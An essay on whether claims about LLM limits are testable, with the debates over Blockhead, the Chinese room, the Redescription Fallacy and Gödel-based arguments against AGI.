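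Astronomy has two famous examples. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could have blamed the theory, but Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path. The case looked much like that of Uranus at first, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

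LLM tests have the same problem. A model that gets a long sum wrong might lack the ability to reason about numbers, or it might be receiving the numbers in an awkward form. GPT-3, an early LLM, processed "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner say that this quirk explains much of why LLMs can struggle with such arithmetic.

Success is also ambiguous, because the model may have solved the problem or may have seen the answer in training. A critic who says "it memorised the answer" may be right, since neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the experimenter assigns the labels at random and there is no rule to learn.

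Popper's rule for judging such explanations was to accept a new assumption only if it made the theory easier to test. "It memorised the answer" passes, because a tester can write a new question and see whether the model still succeeds. "It only seemed to solve the problem" fails if the speaker cannot say what real success would look like.

The same rule applies to definitions. A chemist might insist that lead by definition melts at about 335°C, so that anything with a different melting point is not lead. No experiment could then prove the chemist wrong about lead's melting point, because the statement would no longer describe the metal. Popper concluded that whether a theory is empirical depends both on its wording and on whether its defenders are willing to let it fail. One person can therefore hold "LLMs cannot reason" as a scientific hypothesis while another holds it as an untestable doctrine.

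Imre Lakatos, who worked with Popper and Watkins at the London School of Economics, thought it was a mistake to judge theories one at a time. In a 1970 essay he argued that scientists work within research programmes. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Lakatos thought this was reasonable, because a good idea often needs time and repair before it works. If astronomers had abandoned Newton's theory when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, they would have lost a good theory.

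Lakatos called a research programme progressive when its changes predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates when its changes only explain away known results. Proposing Neptune was a success for Newton's programme because astronomers could predict where the planet would be, and they found it there. They also predicted where to look for Vulcan, but that prediction failed.

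Suppose a critic's programme has "LLMs lack planning" as its hard core, and the critic predicts that LLMs will fail a certain block-stacking puzzle. A new model then solves it. The critic might reply that the model relies on familiar wording and will fail when the blocks have strange names. This is a new prediction, and if the model does fail, the programme has progressed even though the first prediction was wrong. If the critic replies only that the puzzle did not require planning after all, and does the same after each later success, the programme is degenerating. Whether real critics have behaved this way is a historical question.

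Lakatos's standard applies to supporters of scaling too. They can explain any failure by saying that the model was too small, but the explanation counts in their favour only if they correctly predict what size of model will succeed. The standard's weakness is that Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. The standard helps to compare how two programmes have done so far, but it cannot prove that either should be abandoned.

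### Conceptual and mathematical claims

People can check some claims by reasoning instead of observation, so it isn't a flaw that these claims are not empirical. For example, "No bachelor is married" is a conceptual claim, which is true because of what its words mean.

Most conceptual claims about intelligence are much less obvious, and philosophers test them against imagined cases such as Blockhead. If intelligence were only a matter of giving sensible replies, Blockhead would be intelligent, but most philosophers think Blockhead would not be intelligent. They conclude that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its replies. Someone could object that the example is misleading because no real machine could store so many replies.

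A conceptual claim about intelligence supports a conclusion about AI only when combined with a factual claim about AI systems. It may be true by definition that intelligence requires more than looking up stored answers, but concluding that LLMs lack intelligence also requires evidence that looking up stored answers is all they do. Defending the whole argument as a matter of definition hides this need for evidence.

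A mathematical claim needs a proof. The best-known proof about the limits of computers, that of the halting problem, shows that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof covers all programs, so nobody needs to test more of them.

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is beyond computers. No such proof is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, so he sees no logical reason why AI should not eventually match human intelligence. This is a good reply to someone who claims to have proved that no computer can think, but a weaker one to someone who says that LLMs will fail, because a task can be possible for computers in general and still be beyond LLMs. Experiments can provide evidence that a task is beyond LLMs,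 though they can't prove it.

Mathematical claims also depend on facts when people apply them to real systems. If a theorem proves that any system meeting certain conditions has a certain limit, someone still has to show that a particular system meets those conditions. This is harder to settle for the theorems that critics use against AGI than for the simple example below.

### Four meanings of "LLMs cannot plan"

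A sentence such as "LLMs cannot plan" can express an empirical, mathematical, conceptual or untestable claim, depending on what the speaker means by it.

To make the claim empirical, the speaker has to specify the kind of planning, such as planning delivery routes with 20 stops where each customer is home only at certain times. The speaker also has to say how often the model must succeed and whether it may use other software. Without those details, both sides could say that the same test result supports them.

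A mathematical version could use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player must move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then put the others back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves,

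$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1$$

so $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Three discs need 7 moves and 20 discs need 1,048,575. If a model can write at most a million tokens and each move takes at least one token, it cannot write out the solution for 20 discs.

That result is certain, but it doesn't show that LLMs lack a component of intelligence. A person who made one move per second without stopping would need 12 days, and if they hadn't finished after a week, nobody would conclude that they couldn't plan. The model could also write a short program that prints the moves. The proof would still hold, because it assumes that the model writes every move itself, but it would be irrelevant to whether the model can solve the puzzle with a computer.

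In a conceptual version of the claim, the speaker might say that planning means picturing future events, and that LLMs picture nothing. This definition is open to challenge, because some people have no mental images and still plan journeys. The speaker could replace "picturing" with "representing" to include them, but would then need evidence that LLMs do not represent future events.

The untestable version usually contains a word like "really", as in "AI systems don't really plan". The word is harmless if the speaker can explain how real planning differs from an imitation, for example by saying that a system that really plans can adapt when a road closes. Without such an explanation, nothing an AI system did could count as evidence against the claim.

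| Version | What "LLMs cannot plan" means | What would make its holder give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | No LLM of any size, working without other software, will find valid routes for 90% of new 20-stop delivery problems. | An LLM that repeatedly does so on newly written problems. |
| Mathematical | No LLM limited to a million tokens, with at least one token per move, can write out the solution to a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. | An error in the proof. A model with a higher limit would be outside the claim and would not refute it. |
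| Conceptual | Planning means picturing future events in the mind, and LLMs picture nothing. | A clear case of planning without mental pictures, or evidence that LLMs have them. |
| Untestable | Whatever LLMs do, it is never real planning, because something essential is missing. | Nothing that an LLM could do. The holder might still drop the claim because it explains and predicts nothing. |

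## Arguments from the nature of intelligence and of computers

Anyone who claims that general intelligence requires X needs some idea of what general intelligence is. If it has an essence, meaning one feature that makes a thing intelligent, that feature is the obvious candidate for X. If "intelligence" is only a name for a collection of abilities, the necessity premise is harder to defend, because intelligent systems may have no single feature in common.

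### One thing or a collection of abilities

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a collection of many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent on its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another grasps it, another puts it in place, and another only switches the others on in the right order. Minsky asked what magical trick makes us intelligent and answered that "the trick is that there is no trick." He thought the power of the mind came from the variety of its processes. On his view, a machine could fall short of intelligence without lacking any single ingredient, because it had too few kinds of process or because they worked together badly.

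In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader compared intelligence to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games. Chess, patience and catch resemble one another, but no single feature makes them all games. The reader imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People could argue forever about whether this is a game, because the word was never precise enough to settle such a strange case, and LLMs may be an equally strange case for "intelligence". Another reader replied that researchers can study intelligence successfully without an agreed definition.

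Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They deny that this ability is one unified capacity or that anyone can measure it on a single scale without arbitrary choices. Suppose system A scores 9 on language tasks and 3 on physical tasks, while system B scores 5 and 6. If both kinds of task count equally, A has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. If physical tasks count double, B has the higher average, about 5.7 against 5. Nothing about intelligence determines which weights are right. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models…*, goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless", though he exempts the statistical factor that psychologists extract from human test scores.

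A critic who denies that intelligence has an essence can still defend the necessity premise. Bicycles, barges and rockets have little in common, but every vehicle needs a source of energy. Similarly, most of the abilities in the collection might depend on some kind of memory. To show this, the critic needs evidence about how each ability works, not just a definition of intelligence.

Even if intelligence has an essence, AI might have it. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for signs of intelligence in chatbots*, the researcher Hector Zenil counts abstraction and prediction among the features of general intelligence, and his team has designed a test for AI around them. Developers train LLMs to make predictions.

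*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) asks whether human minds have a "special ingredient" that made achievements such as quantum mechanics possible. But hardly anyone has invented anything comparable. If everyone has the ingredient and it seldom leads to such achievements, an AI system's failure to match them is weak evidence that the system lacks it. If only a few geniuses have it, then either general intelligence doesn't require it or most people lack general intelligence.

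### Whether people have general intelligence

Yann LeCun thinks that humans lack general intelligence because their abilities are specialised. In December 2025 he argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had produced chess and the Boeing 747.

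LeCun replied with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he treated each as either on or off. A visual task is then a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible pattern of signals. Two fibres can produce four patterns, and since each pattern can get either answer, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. With $n$ fibres there are $2^n$ patterns and $2^{2^n}$ rules. For a million fibres, $2^n$ is about $10^{301{,}030}$. LeCun then supposed that the brain has $10^{14}$ connections between neurons and that 32 bits describe each one, which gives $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits in all. The share of possible rules that any brain could implement is therefore at most

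$$\frac{2^{\,3.2\times 10^{15}}}{2^{\,10^{301{,}030}}}$$

which is zero for every practical purpose.

The calculation is correct, but the same argument applies to any physical system, since a machine fully described by $B$ bits can implement at most $2^B$ rules. Nearly all the rules in the count are patternless lists of answers that nobody could write down or would want to follow. The calculation therefore shows that "general" can't mean "able to do everything". Hassabis had already granted this, and LeCun himself called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary.

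Hassabis's own standard has a different problem. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran complains that talk of general intelligence confuses human intelligence with Alan Turing's idea of universal computation. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other computing machine, given the right program, but usually much more slowly. If intelligence includes responding in time, the universal machine could be less intelligent than the one it imitates. A new laptop is already universal in Turing's sense, apart from its limited memory, and nobody thinks it intelligent for that reason. Universality is therefore a poor candidate for what AI lacks. Easwaran accepts that people are more general than thermostats. He doubts that they are more general than every animal or artificial system, because people and some of these are each good at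 things the other is not.

### Block's machine and the importance of inner workings

Even if people agreed on which abilities count, they might disagree about whether having them is enough for intelligence. The standard argument that it isn't uses Blockhead, a lookup machine imagined by Ned Block. Its programmers list every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

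Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses the machine to support what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. In a later essay, Block makes a similar point about ordinary descriptions of behaviour. The same arm movements might be throwing or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause.

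The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that the example therefore proves nothing about inner processes. He compares the machine to a suitor whose romantic lines are fine, but who is repeating what a friend whispers to him. This may be a better description of what is wrong with the machine, but an observer still has to learn where the lines come from, which a transcript doesn't show.

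LLMs probably don't work like Block's table, because they can't store enough replies. If ten different words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A network with a trillion ($10^{12}$) parameters can't store a reply for each conversation. If it replies sensibly to most of them anyway, it must be constructing many of its replies, though it might construct them in an unintelligent way.

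Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who also commented on Daily Nous, thinks the size of the table is irrelevant. He says Block's example establishes that an unintelligent system can give good answers, and that LLMs prove such a system doesn't have to be bigger than the universe. The second claim assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Block's example can't show because it is about a different machine.

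Researchers can get evidence about LLMs by looking inside them. In Leiter Reports, the philosopher Cameron Buckner points to "induction heads", small parts of a network that Anthropic's researchers found in LLMs. If a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head finds what followed the first A and raises the probability that the model outputs B next. This works even on random sequences that never appeared in training, so a table of stored sequences can't explain it. Researchers can also change a signal inside the network and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They can therefore check a claim that LLMs lack some mechanism, if the critic says what the mechanism would look like.

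### The case that LLMs already have general intelligence

Chen and colleagues argue in a February 2026 article that we can judge whether a machine is intelligent without examining its internal workings. People attribute intelligence to one another on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues think the same standard should apply to machines. They start from the usual definition of general intelligence in terms of the cognitive tasks a human can do. A system needs breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They decide how much of each is enough by looking at clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

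Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. Johnson mentions a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is superhuman performance, including revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly every human.

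Their reasoning is an inference to the best explanation. Someone who argues this way compares the available explanations of the evidence and accepts the one that explains it best. One way to make this precise is to let $I$ be the hypothesis that a model has general intelligence, $S$ the hypothesis that it only repeats and rearranges stored text, and $E$ its success on a new problem. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid I)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

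Suppose someone initially thinks $S$ is four times as likely as $I$. If an intelligent model would solve the problem 60% of the time and a model that merely rearranges text would solve it only 10% of the time, then success multiplies the odds on $I$ by six, making $I$ more likely than $S$ at odds of 6 to 4. But if $S$ is the hypothesis that the model imitates an intelligent system perfectly, both hypotheses give success a 60% chance, and the odds don't change. Behaviour can count as evidence for intelligence only against a rival hypothesis that predicts worse behaviour. Chen and colleagues also complain of sceptics who revise their hypothesis to accommodate each success.

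They defend their conclusion against several alleged requirements of intelligence, usually by describing something that lacks the requirement but still seems intelligent. This is the right kind of argument, since one real exception would refute a claim that something is necessary for intelligence. Commenters on Daily Nous doubted some of the exceptions.

| Alleged requirement | Reply by Chen and colleagues | Answer from a commenter |
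|---|---|---|
| A body | People would call a brain in a vat intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. | Will Conner: the serious claim is that intelligence needs feedback from its surroundings, and Hawking did have a body. |
| Goals of its own | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. | Conner: general intelligence may include forming new goals in new situations, and the example does not address this. |
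| A model of the world | Having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. | Ali Hasan: this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, and the article does not respond to it. |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. | Elisa Freschi: the gap between infants and LLMs is so large that they must learn in different ways. |

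The chess example works if intelligence is a level of skill that someone has already reached, but it works less well if the alleged requirement is the ability to keep learning, because both masters could go on to learn another game. Daniel Story raised the more general objection that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it biased towards humans when critics bring up tasks that involve moving and handling things. Chen and colleagues could avoid the inconsistency by excluding physical skills from the start, but their conclusion would then be narrower.

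### Feser's reply

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to the article, Feser (2026) argues that the article takes the questions in the wrong order. He thinks we must answer the metaphysical question of what intelligence is before we can ask how to detect it. He says that defining intelligence in terms of "cognitive tasks" is circular if a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence. The definition is also too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry, just as a miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold and not pyrite.

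His third complaint is that the definition lists effects of intelligence but leaves out its essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but those properties follow from its chemical composition, and heavy water has them too. Similarly, he says, skill at language, mathematics and science follows from intelligence. The essence is three connected capacities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

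The history of chemistry doesn't support his order of questions. People could identify samples of gold by colour, weight and resistance to acid long before anyone knew what an atom of gold was. Chemists found gold's essence by studying those samples, and learned that some had been misidentified. Chen and colleagues start from clear cases such as humans and calculators, which is a reasonable way to begin the same kind of inquiry. But chemists went on to examine composition, and colour alone would not have let them tell gold from pyrite. The comparison therefore supports examining mechanisms rather than starting with a definition or relying on behaviour alone.

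Each capacity on Feser's list has two possible meanings. Reasoning logically might mean reliably drawing conclusions that follow from the premises, including in unfamiliar cases. Tests can check for this, and it isn't obvious that the best models lack it. It might instead mean understanding why a conclusion follows, which even perfect performance would not guarantee. Feser intends the stronger meaning, so he needs a reason to think that machines lack this understanding even when they perform well.

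His reason is the way computers work. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However good their tricks are, we know they aren't real magic, because sleight of hand and illusion can only produce an imitation. Similarly, a computer responds to the physical properties of its symbols, not to their meaning. Because the word "love" usually goes with the concept of love, a program can simulate the writing of someone who has the concept. More data or a better algorithm may prevent its occasional mistakes, but he thinks that only makes the simulation more convincing. He therefore treats "it's a simulation" as a conceptual point about the machine's methods, not a hypothesis about the evidence, and thinks it would be silly to weigh it against other explanations of what the machine does.

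The comparison with magic assumes that intelligence, like real magic, requires something beyond physical processes. Sleight of hand can't be real magic because real magic, by definition, doesn't work by ordinary physical means. But if human intelligence comes from ordinary physical events in the brain, then showing that a machine uses ordinary physical means doesn't show that its intelligence is fake.

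Readers of Feser's blog raised the problem that neurons also respond only to physical signals, and no neuron grasps the thought it helps to produce. One reader did so by posting an objection that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Another reader accepted this and replied that no material system handles meaning as such, so human understanding must involve an immaterial intellect. That answer is consistent, but it changes what the argument is about. X is then something that no arrangement of matter has by itself, and the details of computers matter very little.

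Other readers asked which behaviour the argument rules out, and one commenter answered that the argument has nothing to do with behaviour. If so, a program could do all the cognitive work of a human being, and so be AGI as most people use the term, while lacking intelligence in Feser's sense. His conclusion would then be compatible with every forecast about what AI will do. Rapaport (2026) argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take an LLM to be intelligent. For predicting the effects of AI, what the system can do matters more than either. The nature of intelligence may matter more for other questions, such as whether a machine's testimony expresses a belief.

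### Two black boxes, or one

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that the comparison between people and LLMs is unequal from the start. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. Nobody fully knows how the human mind produces its outputs, and we got the concept of intelligence from human beings. But people designed LLMs and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle explains what LLMs do without any mention of understanding. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

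No computer could meet that standard. Each output of an LLM follows from arithmetic on its parameters, plus a random choice among tokens, and the same would be true of a model that cured cancer. The standard also makes human intelligence depend on our not knowing how the brain works. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people say in terms of neurons, people would not count as intelligent by this standard.

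Vannacci might be making the weaker claim that the training objective explains the behaviour. But knowing the objective is different from knowing what the network learned in order to meet it. Knowing that evolution favours animals that leave more offspring doesn't by itself explain how an eye forms an image. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* article with three others, says in Johnson's account that we "lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged." Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an Italian blog post, answers that not knowing every detail of human thought doesn't mean we don't know how our own machines work. That is fair, but the details Bergen says we lack are about the machines.

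Maudlin is right that we should weigh evidence of intelligence differently for people and LLMs. In his comment on Daily Nous, he gives the example of a shopper in a grocery store, who can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing fake fruit, a glance is no longer enough, although the apple looks the same. Developers train LLMs on vast amounts of human writing, so an LLM's fluent answer is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person with no notes. Maudlin accepts inference to the best explanation but insists that it must use all the evidence, including what we know about how a system came to exist.

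When another commenter asked whether any output could persuade him by itself, Maudlin said no. He would want to know that the system works in a way "appropriately similar" to ours, so his doubt is open to evidence about how the system works internally. But, as he says, we don't understand how we work ourselves, so nobody can yet say how similar the system would have to be.

### Searle's Chinese room

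Feser's claim that computers respond to symbols and not to meanings comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to match the characters by shape and pass others back. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

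He later set the argument out in premises. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning they specify what to do with symbols according to their form. Minds have semantics, meaning their thoughts are about something. Syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. It follows that running a program isn't sufficient for having a mind. The conclusion covers every program on every digital computer, including LLMs, but not every artefact. Searle said that people are machines that think, and that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

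Most of the controversy is about whether syntax can be sufficient for semantics. According to the systems reply, the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and characters does. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list, applies this to LLMs, arguing that comprehension belongs to the behaviour of the whole, so looking for it in a network's weights is like looking for it in single neurons. Searle answered the systems reply by arguing that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the matching in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

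The memorising man says no when asked in English whether he understands Chinese, but when asked in Chinese, he writes characters that mean yes. Defenders of the systems reply infer that he now carries a second system that does understand, much as a person's body can do many things that the person doesn't know how to do. Searle thought the only reason to believe that this second system understands was a prior conviction that giving the right answers is enough for understanding, which was the claim he disputed. But Searle can't rule out that possibility by pointing out that the man himself doesn't understand, since nobody claims that the man does.

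According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world. If the computer were in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would have the right connections with actual hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and that he could move the robot's arms by following the rules without knowing that there was a robot. He also pointed out that people who make this reply give up the idea that thinking is only running a program, because they add a relation to the outside world. Someone who thinks meaning consists in such relations can accept that and still hold that a computer with the right connections understands.

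Both replies reflect an underlying disagreement about simulation. Searle observed that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Yet a simulation of a pocket calculator does add. The two sides dispute whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and the Chinese room argument relies on our intuition about that question without giving an independent way to answer it.

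### Whether missing semantics predicts any failure

The Chinese room gives no reason to expect a system without semantics to fail at anything, because in the story the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Anyone who argues that LLMs will fail at some task because they lack semantics needs the further premise that no system without semantics can do that task. The Chinese room can't support this premise, because it is a story about a system without semantics that does the task.

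Critics often take this extra step without noticing. One reader of Leiter Reports argued that LLMs know nothing outside text and cited the economist Gary Smith, who had asked models to draw a possum and label its parts. The drawings were good, but the labels were close to random, with "ear" pointing at a foot. Another reader, who works on computer vision, thought this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had trained the visual parts separately and joined them on later. He expected models to label such drawings correctly within one to three years. The two readers made different predictions, so we can test later models to see who was right. But correct labels wouldn't refute Searle, who could say that the models were following a better rulebook.

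Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, offered another example. Researchers in law had found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explained that LLMs learn from written opinions, while judges often have reasons that they don't write down. This explanation does predict a failure, but the failure would come from information missing from the training data, which developers could partly supply by recording how judges actually decide. The explanation gives no reason to think that computers can't use the information once they have it.

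Understanding in Searle's sense is therefore of little use as the X in a forecast of what AI will fail to do.

### The Redescription Fallacy

Many arguments about LLMs go directly from a description of the machine to a limit on its abilities, without Searle's premises. A typical one is that an LLM only does statistics, linear algebra, or next-token prediction, so it can't reason. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. The critic describes the system in low-level terms that don't mention some ability, then concludes that the system can't have it. They give the example of a piano, which can be described as a set of hammers hitting strings but can still produce harmony.

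The brain is a more pointed example. A neuron takes in signals from other neurons and fires when they push its voltage past a threshold. A complete description of the brain at this level would list billions of firings but no beliefs, jokes or proofs. Yet people can think, so it is invalid to infer that a system lacks an ability because such a description leaves it out.

Someone can avoid this result by saying what makes brains different. Searle says neurons have causal powers that programs lack, though he doesn't identify them. Feser's defenders say neurons don't think on their own either. Each claim is a further premise that needs its own support. A critic who believes neurons alone produce thought, and who only repeats that LLMs are "just" arithmetic, offers no such premise.

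The fallacy also works in the other direction, since hammers and strings can produce harmony but don't do so in every arrangement. Millière and Buckner think the real question is whether an LLM's operations, when properly organised, can carry out the same processes as a mind, and they expect experiments on trained models to answer it.

Sometimes a low-level description does rule out an ability. Early language software often treated a sentence as an unordered "bag of words". Such a program receives the same input for "the dog bit the man" as for "the man bit the dog". Since the same input always gives the same output, it can't tell the user who did the biting, however long its developers train it. This argument is valid because it shows that the program never receives the information it would need to answer correctly. The argument doesn't apply to modern LLMs, which receive information about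 the position of each word.

The same kind of argument shows that an LLM with frozen parameters and no harness can't remember an earlier conversation, because no trace of it reaches the later computation.

The claim that an LLM "only predicts the next token" describes the goal of training and leaves the method open, so it doesn't set a limit of this kind. To predict what follows "4,817 × 29 =" in a reliable text, a network has to produce 139,693. If that calculation never appeared in its training data, the network needs some way to work out the answer. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, therefore say that anyone who dismisses LLMs as "just next-token predictors" must justify the dismissal further.

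*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a preprint with the same title as another letter to *Nature*, warns against inferring general intelligence from success on individual tasks. A system can indeed score well on a familiar task using some narrower ability. But the preprint's summary also says that claims of AGI confuse sophisticated statistical approximation with intelligence itself, which assumes that nothing can be both. A network that approximated human reasoning closely enough, on every kind of problem, might do it by reasoning. To rule that out, a critic has to name a kind of problem on which statistical approximation must fail.

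The usual proposal is that statistical systems interpolate between cases they have seen and can't extrapolate beyond them. In geometry, a new case is an interpolation if it lies within the smallest region without dents that contains all the old cases. With three points on a sheet of paper, that region is the triangle between them. Buckner objects in Leiter Reports that in spaces with very many dimensions almost every new input falls outside the region, and he cites a paper that LeCun co-wrote. One of the results in that paper concerns points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. A new point is likely to be an interpolation only if the number of old points exceeds about

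$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 200 dimensions, that is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ points, far more than the trillions of tokens in an LLM's training data. The formula shows that a system can handle new cases well while hardly ever interpolating in the geometric sense, though it doesn't apply directly to LLMs because text isn't spread evenly through a ball.

Critics usually use these words more loosely, so that interpolating means recombining familiar ideas and extrapolating means having a really new one. One reader of Leiter Reports who believes LLMs only interpolate added that most of what humans do, including in science, is also interpolation. If he is right, extrapolation may explain some of the greatest human achievements, but people don't need it for most of what they do with their general intelligence.

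## Mathematical arguments that AGI is impossible

Several writers claim to have proved that AGI is impossible or permanently out of reach. Their mathematics is mostly sound, and most of the disagreement is about the further claim in each argument that connects the mathematical objects to real minds or machines.

The arguments also differ in the kind of limit they allege, and Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto sorts them on that basis (Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*). A task is uncomputable if no program can do it, and intractable if every program would take impossibly long. It is unlearnable if a fast program exists but training cannot find it from a feasible amount of data. He finds that many sceptical arguments are about learning, even when they sound like claims about what any computer can do.

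### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer can check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic. He did this by constructing a statement G in the language of arithmetic that means "this system cannot prove G".

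1. Suppose the system proves G.
2. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that the system can carry out, so it can also prove that G is provable.
3. "G is provable" is the negation of G, so the system has proved both G and its negation and is inconsistent.
4. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. That is exactly what G means, so G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. In the central passage, which Rapaport quotes, Lucas holds that a machine is a physical version of a formal system, so any consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a G that it cannot prove. He argues that a person can follow the four steps and see that this G is true, so for any such machine, the person can do something it cannot. Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in 1989. As Guerzhoy reads him, Penrose allows that human thought may be a computation,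 but not one that a Turing machine could carry out. In this argument, X is the ability to see mathematical truth, and the class that lacks it includes every digital computer.

The disputed bridge is the claim that a person can see that G is true. The four steps establish only a conditional:

$$\text{the system is consistent} \;\Rightarrow\; G \text{ is true}$$

The machine can prove this conditional too, but Gödel also showed that it cannot prove its own consistency. A person does better than the machine only by knowing that the machine is consistent. Mathematicians have good reason to believe that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but a second computer with stronger axioms can prove it. Rapaport points out that this second computer could then also "see" that the first one's G is true.

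Lucas's argument has to work against a machine that exactly matches his own mathematical reasoning. To outdo that machine, he would have to know that his own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows this about themselves, and very good logicians have been wrong about it. Gottlob Frege spent years building a formal foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it was inconsistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this objection about consistency in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper.

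In 1951 Alan Turing accepted that any machine would fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. But he thought mathematicians' mistakes were an unavoidable consequence of their talent for "sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method". A machine that also makes mistakes might have the same talent. LLMs are machines of this kind, since they assert things they haven't proved and sometimes contradict themselves. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what an inconsistent system can assert.

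The necessity premise also has a problem. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas lacks general intelligence. Similarly, a machine could have a G that it cannot prove and still do every cognitive task that people do. The G of a system with a trillion parameters would have to encode all of them, so no person could read it, let alone see that it was true.

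Penrose's version has an empirical consequence, because it requires some physical process in the brain that no digital computer can imitate. Penrose proposes the quantum effects that Brooks mentioned in his essay. Discovering such a process would be evidence for Penrose's conclusion, but that evidence would come from physics, not from Gödel's theorem.

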